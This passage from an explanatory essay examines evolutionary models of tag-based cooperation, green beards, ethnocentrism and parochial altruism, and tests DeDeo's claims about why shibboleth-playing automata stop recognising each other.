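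Zhang and colleagues used the Snowdrift game, in which a player facing a defector does better by cooperating. For example, if one of two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift refuses to dig, the other would still rather dig alone than stay stuck. Unconditional cooperation is therefore much less risky than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where their finding may not hold.

In all these models, an agent's success depends entirely on a simple game. In *Tags and the Evolution of Cooperation in Complex Environments*, Spector, Klein and Perry gave agents other ways to survive. Their simulated flying agents ran evolving programs, searched for food and had to evolve the ability to reproduce. They could also give energy to a neighbour, which gained only as much as the donor lost. In the work of Riolo and colleagues, the recipient had usually gained ten times what the donor lost. Spector and colleagues compared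 three kinds of recognition in 1,365 runs.

| What agents could compare | Agents that shared energy |
|---|---|
| Whole programs | 27.3% |
| A colour tag | 21.0% |
| Nothing | 12.1% |

The percentages include any agent that gave energy at least once, so they do not measure how much the agents shared. Tags had much of the same effect as comparing agents' programs, even though an agent could change its colour during its lifetime. Spector and colleagues suggest that similar colours may have been a rough sign of similar programs, but they did not test this.

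### Crozier's paradox

Most of these models keep producing new tags by mutation, because otherwise recognition can eliminate the differences it relies on. Suppose everyone helps partners with the same tag, and 60 percent of the population is blue and 40 percent orange. If helping gives the recipient 1 point and takes 0.1 from the helper, blue agents average 0.54 points per meeting and orange agents 0.36. Blue spreads until everyone has it, and the tag then no longer separates relatives from strangers. This is called Crozier's paradox, after the geneticist Ross Crozier. The same pressure exists among machines that use different opening moves as codes.

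Biologists have therefore looked for another reason why rare markers might survive. *Crozier's paradox revisited* proposes that they may survive because animals prefer mates with markers different from their own. Crozier suggested that if recognition uses genes that also protect against disease, rare versions may have an advantage because parasites have adapted to the common ones. *Host–parasite coevolution and the stability of genetic kin recognition* (2023) finds that this works only when parasites adapt quickly and do considerable harm. Even then, it can leave hosts more vulnerable to infection.

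Scott, Grafen and West (2022), in *Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier's paradox and stabilise genetic kin recognition*, argue that recognition can preserve marker diversity by itself. Earlier models gave each individual one encounter and treated a mismatch as a wasted opportunity. Many animals can instead move on and look for another partner. In the model of Scott and colleagues, an individual with a mismatched partner searches again with probability α. If a share *p* of its group has its tag, it eventually finds a match with probability

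*p* / (1 − α(1 − *p*))

| Probability of searching again | Tag shared by 5% | Tag shared by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 34% | 91% |
| 0.99 | 84% | 99% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

When agents can search for partners without limit or penalty, a rare tag is no longer a handicap and can even be an advantage, because a match on it is better evidence of kinship. Suppose one encounter in ten is with a close relative who has the same tag, and the rest are with random strangers. Relatives then make up only 18 percent of matches if half the strangers have the tag, but 69 percent if 5 percent of them do. Mimics can therefore spread more easily among agents with common tags, while helpers become concentrated among those with rare ones. Rare tags then spread until they lose this advantage.

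Scott and colleagues found that when searching was unlimited and carried no penalty, tag diversity survived wherever kin selection favoured helping according to tags. It survived under fewer conditions when searching carried a penalty or individuals often gave up. This is probably because an individual with a rare tag finds far fewer matches, even when it searches again nine times out of ten, as the table shows. The argument therefore applies better to animals that live among relatives and can choose whom to help than to bacteria, which have less control over whom they meet.

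### Programs, ants and bacteria

In *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting* (2011), Clune, Goldsby and colleagues tested the theory with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. The organisms could choose whom to help by kinship, by overall genetic similarity or by a green-beard rule that identified carriers of the helping gene perfectly. Selection always favoured the most accurate method available.

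Clune and colleagues also let the amount of help evolve. It did not increase when all green-beard helpers had the same marker. The green-beard rule excluded organisms that had the marker but gave no help from the start, but those that gave less help still received as much as the others. The amount of help increased stably only when a mutation that changed it also changed the colour of the beard, because helpers could then direct their help to organisms that were equally generous.

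Laurent Keller and Kenneth Ross reported a natural green beard in *Selfish genes: a green beard in the red fire ant* (1998). In the colonies they studied, which had several queens, every egg-laying queen had one copy of version B and one of version b of a gene called Gp-9. Workers killed queens with two copies of B when those queens began to reproduce, while queens with two copies of b die young for other reasons. The killers were mainly workers that carried b, and they seemed to recognise their victims by an odour that could rub off on other ants.

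Keller and Ross concluded that b is linked to a green-beard gene. The ants fit the theory because the same inherited variant affects both a queen's odour and the workers' response to it. But the workers favour carriers by killing queens that lack b, whereas Hamilton's example involved giving help. Queens with two copies of b also die early, which keeps b from replacing B completely, so the difference workers detect survives for a reason unrelated to recognition.

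Rendueles and colleagues (2015) studied populations of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* descended from a common ancestor and looked at whether their colonies merged when they met. *Parallels and promising directions* (Maddamsetti and Bower-Bir, 2018) describes how strains quickly evolved to distinguish one another as a side effect of adapting to their environment, without direct selection for recognition. A refusal to merge does not necessarily mean that a strain helps its own members, but it is a difference that selection can act on. Maddamsetti and Bower-Bir compare the process to isolated languages drifting apart until their speakers can no longer understand each other.

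## From favouring copies to fighting outsiders

An agent that favours its copies can exclude everyone else by withholding help, by defecting against them permanently, or by giving up some of its own payoff to harm them. The agent gives up something different in each case, so selection favours each behaviour under different conditions.

In the tag models of Riolo and colleagues and their successors, agents only withhold help, which saves them the cost of giving it.

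The "war" of the shibboleth machines is permanent defection, which requires a repeated game. A machine that defects loses nothing in the current round, but it gives up the cooperation that might have followed.

An agent does costly harm when it gives up points in an encounter to lower an outsider's score. Shibboleth machines can't do this, because no move in the Prisoner's Dilemma lowers both a player's own score and its partner's in the same round.

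| Kind of exclusion | Example | Change for the agent | Change for the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding help | Refusing to give 1 point at a cost of 0.1 | +0.1 | −1 |
| Permanent defection | War with Tit-for-Tat over 100 rounds, instead of a return to cooperation | −193 | −198 |
| Costly harm | Paying 0.1 to take away 1 point | −0.1 | −1 |

### Four strategies on a grid

In 2006, Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod published a simulation in which withholding help from other groups evolves from a random start. *Why Is Ethnocentrism More Common Than Humanitarianism?* (Shultz, Hartshorn and Kaznatcheev, 2009) describes how the simulation works and tests two explanations of its result.

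Agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 places. The edges join up, so every place has four neighbours. Each agent has one of four tags, a rule for partners with its own tag and a rule for partners with any other tag. The grid starts empty, and each cycle has four steps:

1. A new agent with random traits appears in a random empty place.
2. Every agent starts with a 12 percent chance of reproducing and plays a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with each neighbour. Helping lowers the helper's chance by 1 percentage point and raises the recipient's by 3.
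3. Agents take turns in random order to reproduce, each with the chance it has reached, if a neighbouring place is empty. Offspring inherit the tag and both rules, and each trait mutates with a probability of 0.5 percent.
4. Each agent dies with a probability of 10 percent.

The two rules allow four strategies. The table shows their average shares at the end of 2,000 cycles.

| Strategy | Own tag | Other tags | Share of population |
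|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | helps | refuses | 75% |
| Humanitarian | helps | helps | 15% |
| Selfish | refuses | refuses | 8% |
| Traitorous | refuses | helps | 2% |

Doubling or halving the size of the grid, the number of tags, or the cost and benefit of helping had little effect on these shares. Roberts and Sherratt's objection to the work of Riolo and colleagues does not apply to this model, because its agents can refuse to help partners with their own tag.

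Tags in this model have no built-in link to behaviour, so an ethnocentric agent will help a selfish one that shares its tag. But offspring appear next to their parents, so neighbours with the same tag are usually relatives that follow the same rules. An ethnocentric agent surrounded by four copies of itself gains 2 percentage points from each, which raises its chance of reproducing from 12 to 20 percent, while a selfish agent among four copies stays at 12 percent, barely above its chance of dying.

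Traitorous agents get nothing from their copies either, and they also help outsiders that may give nothing back. *Green-beard effect predicts the evolution of traitorousness in the two-tag Prisoner's dilemma* argues that their prospects can be better when there are only two tags. This is probably because all outsiders then share one tag, so traitors with different tags can help each other. Agents in Schlag's two-message example likewise did best with partners who had sent the other message.

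### Why ethnocentrics win

Ethnocentric and humanitarian agents behave identically towards their own group, so the difference between them must come from encounters with agents that have other tags. Shultz and colleagues consider two explanations. Under the "direct" hypothesis, ethnocentrics exploit humanitarians wherever clusters with different tags meet. Under the "free-rider-suppression" hypothesis, ethnocentrics win because they cope better with selfish and traitorous agents from other groups, which humanitarians keep helping.

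The payoffs show how much each effect could matter. Suppose an agent at the edge of its cluster has three neighbours of its own kind and one from a cluster with another tag. The table gives the chances that agents on each side of the border reproduce.

| Border between | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric and humanitarian | 21% | 17% |
| Ethnocentric and selfish | 18% | 12% |
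| Humanitarian and selfish | 17% | 15% |

Humanitarians outreproduce selfish agents because the help they get from their own group outweighs what they give to outsiders at the border. Ethnocentrics have a larger lead over selfish agents, but humanitarians fall behind only when they meet ethnocentrics.

Shultz and colleagues followed 50 simulated worlds cycle by cycle. Humanitarians kept pace with ethnocentrics until about cycle 300, when the population levelled off at just under 1,600 agents. After that, ethnocentrics gained and humanitarians declined. Both hypotheses predict this timing, since clusters have to collide before their members can exploit or suppress each other.

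The researchers then found a correlation of −0.99 between the numbers of ethnocentrics and humanitarians after cycle 300. Controlling for the number of selfish agents left it unchanged. They took this as support for the direct hypothesis, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the two strategies made up about nine tenths of a population that had stopped growing, so one could hardly increase without the other falling.

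Removing strategies from the simulation gave a much better test of whether humanitarians lose because they can't cope with free riders. If that were the reason, they would do poorly even without ethnocentrics. Instead, they dominated selfish and traitorous agents about as well as ethnocentrics did. When the same three researchers later repeated these runs, humanitarians averaged 1,368 agents, against 115 selfish and 150 traitorous ones. With ethnocentrics in place of humanitarians, the averages were 1,395 ethnocentric, 139 selfish and 32 traitorous agents. Traitors clearly did better among humanitarians, but humanitarians were still almost as numerous as ethnocentrics were in their own runs.

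In another experiment, the researchers gave humanitarians an early lead by making every immigrant in the first 20 cycles a humanitarian. Ethnocentrics still dominated by about cycle 300. The direct hypothesis is therefore much better supported as an explanation of who wins.

### The cost of telling groups apart

An ethnocentric agent has to distinguish between partners, while a humanitarian does not. Modelled as finite automata, ethnocentric agents need two states and humanitarians need one. In *The Cognitive Cost of Ethnocentrism*, Kaznatcheev (2010) asked how large a reproductive penalty this ability could carry before it stopped being worthwhile. He lowered discriminating agents' chance of reproducing by a fixed amount in every cycle, whether or not they met an outsider. Agents in his version started with a 10 percent chance of reproducing, and receiving help raised it by 2.5 percentage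 points instead of 3.

Humanitarians overtook ethnocentrics when discrimination cost between 0.4 and 0.45 percentage points per cycle, less than half the cost of helping one neighbour once. The number of humanitarians rose from about 200 to about 1,000 as the cost of discrimination increased.

A rough calculation suggests why the threshold is so low. On Hammond and Axelrod's full grid, an agent has about 2.5 neighbours on average, and a little under a fifth of encounters are between agents with different tags. Each time an ethnocentric agent refuses to help an outsider, it avoids a 1-percentage-point drop in its chance of reproducing, so discrimination preserves about half a point per cycle. If the ability to discriminate lowers that chance by more than this, an agent does better by helping everyone.

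Cooperation fell slightly when humanitarians took over, from about 95.5 to 91.5 percent of choices. Selfish agents became roughly five times as common, and their refusals outweighed the extra help between groups. Kaznatcheev concludes that suppressing free riders helps keep cooperation high in ethnocentric populations, although this suppression doesn't explain why ethnocentrics beat humanitarians. He suggests that ethnocentrism might be essential for the levels of cooperation that complex societies need.

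*The Geography of Ethnocentrism* casts doubt on that suggestion. It reports that more cooperation evolves when groups are removed from Hammond and Axelrod's model, and that their findings depend on how the model represents geography. Kaznatcheev kept the tags but imposed a reproductive penalty for using them, so the two experiments test slightly different things. But if cooperation does better without any groups, its survival in this model must depend mainly on local reproduction.

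### Mating across group lines

All these agents reproduce alone. In *Cooperative Intergroup Mating Can Overcome Ethnocentrism in Diverse Populations*, Mouri and Shultz (2015) had agents reproduce in pairs instead. Each agent meets one of its eight neighbours at random, and the two can mate if at least one is willing to cooperate with the other. Their offspring inherits each cooperation rule from one of its parents.

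In the simplest version, the offspring also takes its tag from one parent. Humanitarians then dominated when the helper lost less than 40% of what the recipient gained, and ethnocentrics dominated when it lost more. Humanitarians have an advantage at borders because they can mate with any neighbour, while two ethnocentrics with different tags can never mate. This advantage can outweigh the help humanitarians give away there.

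Mouri and Shultz tested which parts of the change mattered. Humanitarians never dominated if agents cloned themselves, could mate only within their group, or mated with neighbours regardless of cooperation. The reversal therefore depends on mating that crosses group lines and requires cooperation. Ethnocentrics also came back if children of mixed parents counted as members of both groups. The groups then largely merged into one, which left ethnocentrics few outsiders to refuse.

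Mouri and Shultz also report more cooperation under humanitarian dominance than under ethnocentric dominance, the opposite of Kaznatcheev's finding. However, they compare a setting in which helpers give up 20 percent of the benefit they provide with one in which they give up 60 percent. Cooperation fell in all their simulations as helpers had to give up more, so the comparison does not show that the humanitarians caused the difference.

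### Tags that undermine cooperation

García, van Veelen and Traulsen (2014) found in *Evil green beards* that recognisable tags can undermine cooperation that is already secure, although biologists usually think of tags as helping cooperation get started among defectors. They combined tags with assortment, the tendency of agents to meet their own kind more often than by chance. On a grid, assortment arises because offspring live next to their parents.

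When assortment was low, the populations went through the familiar cycles of tag-based cooperation and defection. When it was high, agents used tags to withhold cooperation from those without the tag. Without tags, high assortment would have led agents to help everyone.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent meets its own kind with probability *a* and otherwise meets a random member of a large population. Helping gives the recipient *b* points and takes *c* from the helper. If everyone helps everyone, each agent averages *b* − *c*. The table shows what a rare newcomer scores, with figures for *b* = 1, *c* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.5.

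| | Average score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Residents that help everyone | *b* − *c* | 0.90 |
| Newcomer that helps nobody | (1 − *a*)*b* | 0.50 |
| Newcomer with a new tag that helps only its own tag | *b* − *ac* | 0.95 |

The selfish newcomer fails as long as *ab* is greater than *c*. The newcomer with the new tag gets help from everyone but helps only its copies, so it does better than the residents unless agents meet only their own kind. Ethnocentrics have the same advantage over humanitarians at borders on the grid.

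The advantage disappears once the tag has spread through the whole population, because everyone then helps everyone and averages 0.90, as before. As in Traulsen and Schuster's waves of tolerance, another tag can invade once drift has left more than 90 percent of the population helping without checking tags. Assortment does not change this threshold.

Selection easily favours agents with an evil green beard because they avoid the loss of fitness that comes from helping. Despite the name, they don't sacrifice any fitness to harm others.

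### When it pays to do harm

Harming others at a loss to oneself, which biologists call spite, is harder to explain. Suppose an agent loses *c* points to take *d* points from a random partner. If attackers target everyone they meet, then in a large population attackers and non-attackers lose the same amount from being attacked, so attackers always end up *c* points behind.

Recognition changes this. Let a share *p* of the population have a marker and attack only those without it, with everyone getting one random chance to attack and one to be a target. The average scores are:

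- attacker: −*c*(1 − *p*)
- outsider: −*dp*

Attackers score higher than outsiders if *p*, the attackers' share of the population, is greater than *c*/(*c* + *d*). With *c* = 0.1 and *d* = 1, that threshold is about 9 percent. When attackers make up 5 percent of the population, they average −0.095 points and outsiders average −0.05, so the attackers die out. At 20 percent, attackers average −0.08 and outsiders −0.2.

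Hamilton's rule gives the same condition. Relatedness, *r*, compares a recipient's chance of carrying the gene with the population average, so it is negative for someone less likely than average to have it. For someone who certainly lacks the gene, *r* is −*p*/(1 − *p*). A harm of *d* is a benefit of −*d*, so *rb* > *c* becomes *dp*/(1 − *p*) > *c*. When the gene is rare, outsiders are hardly less related to the attacker than average, so harming them does almost nothing to help the gene spread.

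A green beard that helps its carriers can spread from very low numbers, while one that harms outsiders has to start from higher numbers. If two groups with different markers attack each other on equal terms, the larger group wins, and the same is true of machines that use rival codes.

Mimics also affect the two kinds of green beard differently. A mimic that has the harmful marker but never attacks avoids losing *c* each time it meets an outsider. That advantage shrinks as outsiders become rarer and disappears when everyone has the marker, because there is nobody left to attack. With a helpful beard, the mimic's advantage is largest when everyone has the marker, because every encounter calls for help. A harmful marker should therefore be easier to keep once it has taken over. It also gains its carriers nothing in absolute terms. No one in this example ever scores above zero, and attackers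 spread only because their victims lose more.

In small populations, harming others can benefit an agent even without recognition, because weakening anyone else improves the attacker's relative position. A single attacker among *N* agents loses *c*, while the others lose an average of *d*/(*N* − 1). With the figures above, the attacker loses less than the others do on average if there are fewer than 11 agents. The same reasoning applies to a large population in which each agent competes for places with only a few neighbours.

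### Parochial altruism and war

Human fighters often risk their lives for people who are not close relatives. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, asked how this behaviour could have evolved among hunter-gatherers. They call it parochial altruism, meaning hostility to other groups that puts the individual at a disadvantage but benefits the rest of their own group. They define war as fighting that kills people on both sides.

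Their simulation has 20 groups of 26 adults. Two imaginary genes, which recombine freely, determine whether each adult is altruistic and whether they are parochial (hostile to other groups), which gives four types.

| Type | Contributes to own group | Gains from peaceful contact with outsiders | Fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | yes | no | yes |
| Tolerant altruist | yes | yes | no |
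| Parochial nonaltruist | no | no | no |
| Tolerant nonaltruist | no | yes | no |

An altruist who contributes gives up 0.01 units of payoff and produces 0.02, which the whole group shares equally. The altruist gets back less than 0.001. Peaceful contact gives each tolerant person 0.001 for every tolerant member of the other group.

In each generation, every group meets one other group. The meeting turns hostile with probability 1 − *t*₁*t*₂, where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the shares of tolerant people in the two groups, so one intolerant group is enough to make it hostile. A hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. Evenly matched groups therefore seldom fight, an assumption Choi and Bowles base on the behaviour of humans and other primates.

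The larger the difference in fighters, the more likely the stronger group is to win. Otherwise, the war ends in a draw. In either case, 14 percent of the fighters on both sides die. A defeated group then loses a further share of its survivors, whether or not they fought, equal to 2.5 times the difference between the groups' shares of parochial altruists. The winners' children fill the empty places in both groups.

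Suppose one group is 70 percent parochial altruists and 20 percent tolerant people, and another is 50 percent parochial altruists and 40 percent tolerant people. When the two groups meet, there is a 92 percent chance that the meeting is hostile and about an 18 percent chance that it leads to war. If the stronger group wins, it loses about a tenth of its members, and the defeated group loses a little over half.

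### Peaceful and warlike regimes

Over many thousands of generations, the simulated populations spent most of their time in one of two regimes.

| | Peaceful | Warlike |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists and parochials, each | about 15% | about 85% |
| Parochial altruists | 4% | about two thirds |
| Hostile meetings | 24% | about three quarters |

Populations occasionally switched between the two regimes by chance. A change to the warlike regime could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. In that regime, war killed 3.6 percent of the population per generation. Wars were most frequent when parochial altruists made up 40 to 70 percent of the population, because groups then differed most. Above that range, groups became evenly matched and fought less.

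Altruism cannot spread by itself in this model. An altruist has fewer children than a nonaltruist in the same group, and groups stay the same size in peacetime, so a generous group sends out no more descendants than a selfish one. Hostility to outsiders cannot spread by itself either. If 85 percent of the other group is tolerant, a parochial person misses out on about 0.022 units from peaceful contact, twice what an altruist contributes. Without altruists, nobody fights, so the group makes no conquests to offset this loss.

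People with both traits bring about wars and win them. Yet a parochial altruist would usually leave more descendants by switching to another type, even after allowing for the greater risk of defeat that the switch would bring. Choi and Bowles attribute the type's success to which groups fight each other. Since evenly matched groups avoid war, most parochial altruists who fight face groups with fewer of their kind. Parochial altruists are therefore overrepresented among the people who benefit from a victory and underrepresented among those who die in defeat.

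A parochial altruist in the model can tell its own group from others but, unlike an agent with a shibboleth, can't recognise its copies. It fights for selfish group members as readily as for altruistic ones. Each generation, a quarter of people move to a random group and immediately count as members. Larger groups and more migration both reduced the share of parochial altruists and the number of war deaths, because they made groups more alike.

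### How far the war model reaches

Part of the link between altruism and hostility comes from the rules of the simulation, which allow only parochial altruists to fight. Choi and Bowles reason, plausibly, that nonaltruists would not risk death for their group, but tolerant altruists don't fight even when another group attacks them. If tolerant altruists fought back, a group could defend itself without being hostile, and altruism might need less help from parochialism. Leaving out this kind of defence favours the conclusion that the two traits had to evolve together.

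Other modelling choices make the result harder to get. People choose mates at random within their group and the genes recombine freely, so reproduction doesn't tie the two traits together. In a version where the winning fighters mated with the surviving losers, parochial altruism did even better. Reasonable changes in what contributors give up and the benefit they produce made little difference.

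The warlike regime also requires less killing than Choi and Bowles think took place among early humans. They compare its 3.6 percent with an estimate from archaeological and ethnographic evidence that is more than three times as high. That estimate comes from earlier work by Bowles, so the comparison depends on how accurately he interpreted limited evidence.

An experiment in Papua New Guinea provides evidence of the behaviour itself. People there gave more to members of their own language group. They also paid to punish ungenerous people, and when someone had treated a member of their group badly, they punished that person more severely if he or she was an outsider. This is costly harm to outsiders, as the model would predict. But the targets had broken a norm first, and the experiment can't show whether the participants inherited this tendency or learned it.

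Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence that the two genes exist, and that their model shows only how a warlike predisposition could have evolved if there is one. They add that upbringing and teaching can redirect or override hostility to outsiders. Vilela Mendes (2025) goes further in *Sustainability, behavior patterns and crises*, which builds on their model and says that parochial cooperation "seems to be biologically encoded", a claim for which the simulation provides no evidence.

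Montrey and Shultz (2019), in *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism*, raise a different problem for models of conflict, which assume that groups compete. People favour their own group even when an experimenter has assigned the groups arbitrarily and nothing depends on them. A disposition shaped by real conflicts might respond to any label, but Montrey and Shultz offer an explanation that needs neither conflict nor selection.

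In one simulation, 1,000 agents repeatedly played the Prisoner's Dilemma with ten neighbours each and learned from experience how likely each neighbour was to cooperate. Two arbitrary tags divided the population into groups. When agents tracked every neighbour separately, they cooperated about 84 percent of the time, both within and between groups. The researchers then made agents treat all members of the other group as a single individual, an exaggerated form of the human tendency to see outsiders as alike.

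Cooperation collapsed between the groups but survived within them. After an outsider defected, an agent expected less cooperation from the outsider's whole group and defected against its other members too. Those members retaliated against the agent and its group, which drew in more neighbours. These agents defect against outsiders much as a shibboleth machine does, although they have no code to check and no copies to protect. The effect was weaker when there were more groups, because agents held each defection against fewer neighbours.

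## Why copies stop recognising each other

Shibboleth machines apply the same rule to relatives as to everyone else. If a descendant gets one move of the code wrong, the others defect against it permanently, as they would against any outsider, so a copying error can start a conflict inside the group. DeDeo thinks such errors ended the first era of cooperation in his simulation, around generation 450. In his Nautilus essay, he compares the result to an autoimmune disease, in which the body's defences attack the body.

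DeDeo attributes the end of cooperation to divergence. The machines still reward whoever gives their code, but they no longer all have the same code. Mimicry can also end cooperation. Mimics match their partners' opening moves and defect afterwards, whereas diverged machines stop matching each other during the opening. DeDeo's plot shows the level of cooperation, which drops in both cases, so readers have only his word that the cause was divergence.

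### What each mistake earns

The damage mimicry can do depends on whether anyone can punish it. The table compares a one-shot game played after an exchange of messages with a 100-round game that opens with the code C D D C D C. In the long game, a machine responds to any defection after the code by defecting permanently. Each figure is the payoff a lone agent earns from a loyal code user.

| Agent | One-shot game | 100 rounds |
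|---|---|---|
| Loyal copy | 3 | 294 |
| Mimic: right code, then defects | 5 | 110 |
| Diverged: last move of the code wrong | 1 | 108 |

In the one-shot game, selection removes agents with a garbled signal and spreads mimics. In Miller and colleagues' model, mimics ended outbreaks of cooperation within a few generations, which leaves little time for codes to diverge.

In the long game, mimics do almost as badly as agents with the wrong code. As long as the machines keep punishing defection after the opening, mimicry can't end cooperation, so divergence is the more likely cause. But selection removes diverged machines too, and DeDeo's explanation has to account for that.

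### A changed code dies out

Suppose a mutant plays D instead of C in the sixth round and expects D from its partner. Against its parent, the first five moves match and earn each machine 9 points. The mutant then gets 5 points and the parent 0, and both defect for the remaining 94 rounds. The mutant wins the match 108 to 103.

| | Partner has old code | Partner has new code |
|---|---|---|
| **Old code** | 294 | 103 |
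| **New code** | 108 | 292 |

But in a large population, the parents earn 294 points from one another. The mutant's score is 37 percent of theirs, so its line soon dies out. Machines with the new code would outscore those with the old code only if they made up more than 49.6 percent of the population.

Even this mutant depends on luck, because a new last move requires three changes to the automaton shown earlier: the move in state 6 and both exits from that state. If only the move changes, the mutant plays D but still enters Peace only when its opponent plays C. Against its parent, it therefore enters Peace while the parent enters War. It then earns 107 points in total if it punishes defection in Peace, and only 14 if it doesn't. It also rejects its own copies, because they play D as well.

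Errors that impair recognition don't accumulate, because selection removes each one while it is rare. This contradicts DeDeo, who writes that errors accumulated until the machines stopped recognising one another.

### Changes that selection can't see

In his Nautilus follow-up, DeDeo blames "errors induced by neutral drift", which is a more plausible explanation. The automaton's eight states have 24 entries in total, a move and two exits for each state. A game between two copies uses only 14 of these. The other ten are the six exits for a wrong move in the code, the exit for a defection in Peace, and all three entries of the War state. As long as everyone plays the same code, mutations in those ten entries are neutral because they don't affect anyone's score.

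Hidden changes affect which newcomers can succeed. The table starts with a large population of machines that punish defection in Peace, and gives the share that must carry a hidden change before a particular newcomer outscores the residents.

| Hidden change | Newcomer that can invade | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates in Peace after a defection | Mimic | 49.5% |
| Cooperates in War | Always Defect | 48% |
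| Enters Peace after a defection in round 6 | Machine that defects in round 6 | 99% |

Copies still recognise each other after either change. The first change removes the punishment for mimicry, so a mimic earns 482 points instead of 110 from each machine with this change. Mimicry can therefore end cooperation in repeated games too, but only after drift has spread this change. The second change lets in defectors that don't know the code.

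The third change does alter the code. Once almost every machine ignores a defection in round 6, a mutant that defects there earns 296 points from each of them, while they earn 294 from one another. The mutant spreads without a war, and the code becomes C D D C D D. Copies now earn 292 points from one another, two fewer than before.

A machine that still had the original code and exits would fight these newcomers, but in a well-mixed population hardly any such machines are left by then. If two parts of a population drifted separately, though, each could change its code in this way, and their descendants could fight when they met. The soil bacteria whose colonies stopped merging are a loose parallel. DeDeo doesn't mention separate groups, so this route to a civil war adds an assumption to his essay.

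Each row of the table is an indirect invasion. In García and van Veelen's simulations, these made up more than 80 percent of transitions in populations above 500 and up to 100 percent in populations of 1,000.

These figures don't test codes directly, because the runs plotted in their 2018 article use games that last four rounds on average, too short for a six-move opening to be useful. Still, drift would explain why a code could work for 150 generations and then fail suddenly. Hidden changes take time to become common, and they have no visible effect until the right newcomer arrives.

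### How many copying errors a code survives

Selection can also fail because new errors appear faster than it removes old ones. Longer codes are more vulnerable. If each move has a 1 percent chance of being miscopied, an offspring inherits a six-move code intact with probability 0.99⁶, or 94 percent, and a twelve-move code with probability 89 percent. But the longer code excludes strangers better, since the chance that a stranger choosing each move by coin toss passes the test falls from 1 in 64 to 1 in 4,096.

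Doubling the code therefore shuts out another 1.5 percent of such strangers and loses another 5 percent of offspring. That might be worthwhile while strangers are common, but not for a machine that already dominates and meets mostly its own descendants.

How far the errors spread depends on selection. Let *Q* be the probability that an offspring inherits the code intact, and *p* the share of the population that has it. Suppose that damaged codes match nobody's, and that every fight leaves a machine with about 104 points, the average over the six places where the code could break. Machines with the intact code then average 104 + 190*p* points and the rest average 104. If the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to the score, *p* stays the same from one generation to the next when

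*Q*(104 + 190*p*) = 104 + 190*p*²

This has a solution only if *Q* is at least about 0.75. Below that, too few offspring inherit the code for selection to preserve it. The table gives the stable shares, with the scores adjusted for the longer code, which repeats the six moves.

| Errors per move | Six moves: inherited intact | Six moves: share with code | Twelve moves: inherited intact | Twelve moves: share with code |
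|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 91% | 89% | 80% |
| 2% | 89% | 81% | 78% | 56% |
| 3% | 83% | 70% | 69% | code lost |
| 5% | 74% | code lost | 54% | code lost |

Stronger selection would let a code persist even if fewer offspring inherited it. If each parent were the winner of a contest between two randomly drawn agents, as in Miller and colleagues' model, a code could persist as long as more than half of the offspring inherited it.

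However, a high mutation rate is unlikely to explain the collapse DeDeo describes. If errors had been too frequent for selection to clear, the machine could not have taken over. A rate just below that limit would allow a takeover followed by a collapse by chance. At an error rate of 4 percent per move, for example, 58 percent of machines keep a six-move code intact, and selection eliminates the code if chance takes that share below 21 percent. But DeDeo describes near-complete domination by a single machine, which doesn't fit a population where two fifths have a damaged code.

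Mutation can destroy cooperation, but *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) finds that it can also promote it in the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) finds that in games of known length, rarer mutation can make cooperation rarer too. As the mutation rate fell, recurring phases of cooperation disappeared when the set of strategies was small. With a larger set, they often continued but took up less and less of each cycle, because the strategies that allow cooperation to restart had to return through slow drift. A low mutation rate could therefore protect an established code but delay the next one.

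### Do less tolerant machines win?

DeDeo also offers a more general reason for the collapse. He imagines a variety of machine that takes less care to avoid killing members of its own tribe, and predicts that it will drive its more cautious relatives to extinction. He suspects there is a theorem behind this but says he hasn't proved it.

The mutant with the changed last move is a simple test of the conjecture. It attacks its parent in round 6 and wins the match by 108 to 103, so in a population of two it is slightly more likely to reproduce. If there are two parents, each earns 294 points from the other and 103 from the mutant, an average of 198.5, while the mutant still averages 108. Its disadvantage grows with each additional parent. With these payoffs, the conjecture fails as soon as the more cautious machines have another machine to cooperate with.

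Intolerance could also mean strictness about errors. Suppose some machines overlook one wrong move in the code and others overlook none. If everyone plays the code perfectly, both kinds score the same. If 5 percent of partners make one inherited mistake but are tolerant and otherwise loyal, a tolerant machine cooperates with them and scores nearly 10 points more per game than a strict one. But tolerance also lets a coin-tossing stranger pass 11 percent of the time instead of 1.6 percent, and mutants can profit by defecting in the round that their partners overlook. Selection still favours tolerant machines as long as most partners who get one move wrong are loyal relatives.

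The conjecture would hold under other assumptions. If each contest involved only two machines and the winner replaced the loser, a lead of 5 points would be enough. It would also hold if war killed the loser and left the attacker nearly unharmed, as DeDeo's talk of killing suggests, but permanent defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma harms both sides almost equally. Strictness would also be an advantage if most agents with a slightly wrong code were exploiters.

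DeDeo's account of the collapse may hold without the conjecture. Strict machines don't have to outcompete tolerant ones if they can become common by drift while all the machines use the same code. The population would then be less able to absorb the next error. But a single error still harms its carrier far more than it harms other machines, so this fragility alone doesn't produce a civil war.

### Errors in play

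A copying error changes a machine permanently and passes to its offspring. An error in play affects a single move, but it can set two perfect copies against each other. The machine may make the wrong move, which is an implementation error, or misread its partner's move, which is a perception error.

The punishment that keeps mimics out also turns copies against each other when such errors occur. Suppose each move goes wrong 1 percent of the time. Two copies get through the six-move code without a mistake in 89 percent of games. If they also respond to any later defection by defecting forever, they must avoid mistakes in all 200 moves of a 100-round game, which happens only 13 percent of the time. On average, they stay in step for about 43 rounds. A machine that ignored defections after the code would avoid most of these breakdowns, but mimics could exploit it.

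Designers can make handshakes more resistant to noise with error-correcting codes, as the Southampton team did. Noise may prevent handshakes from evolving without a designer, which is one possible reason why TF3, from Knight and colleagues, has none.

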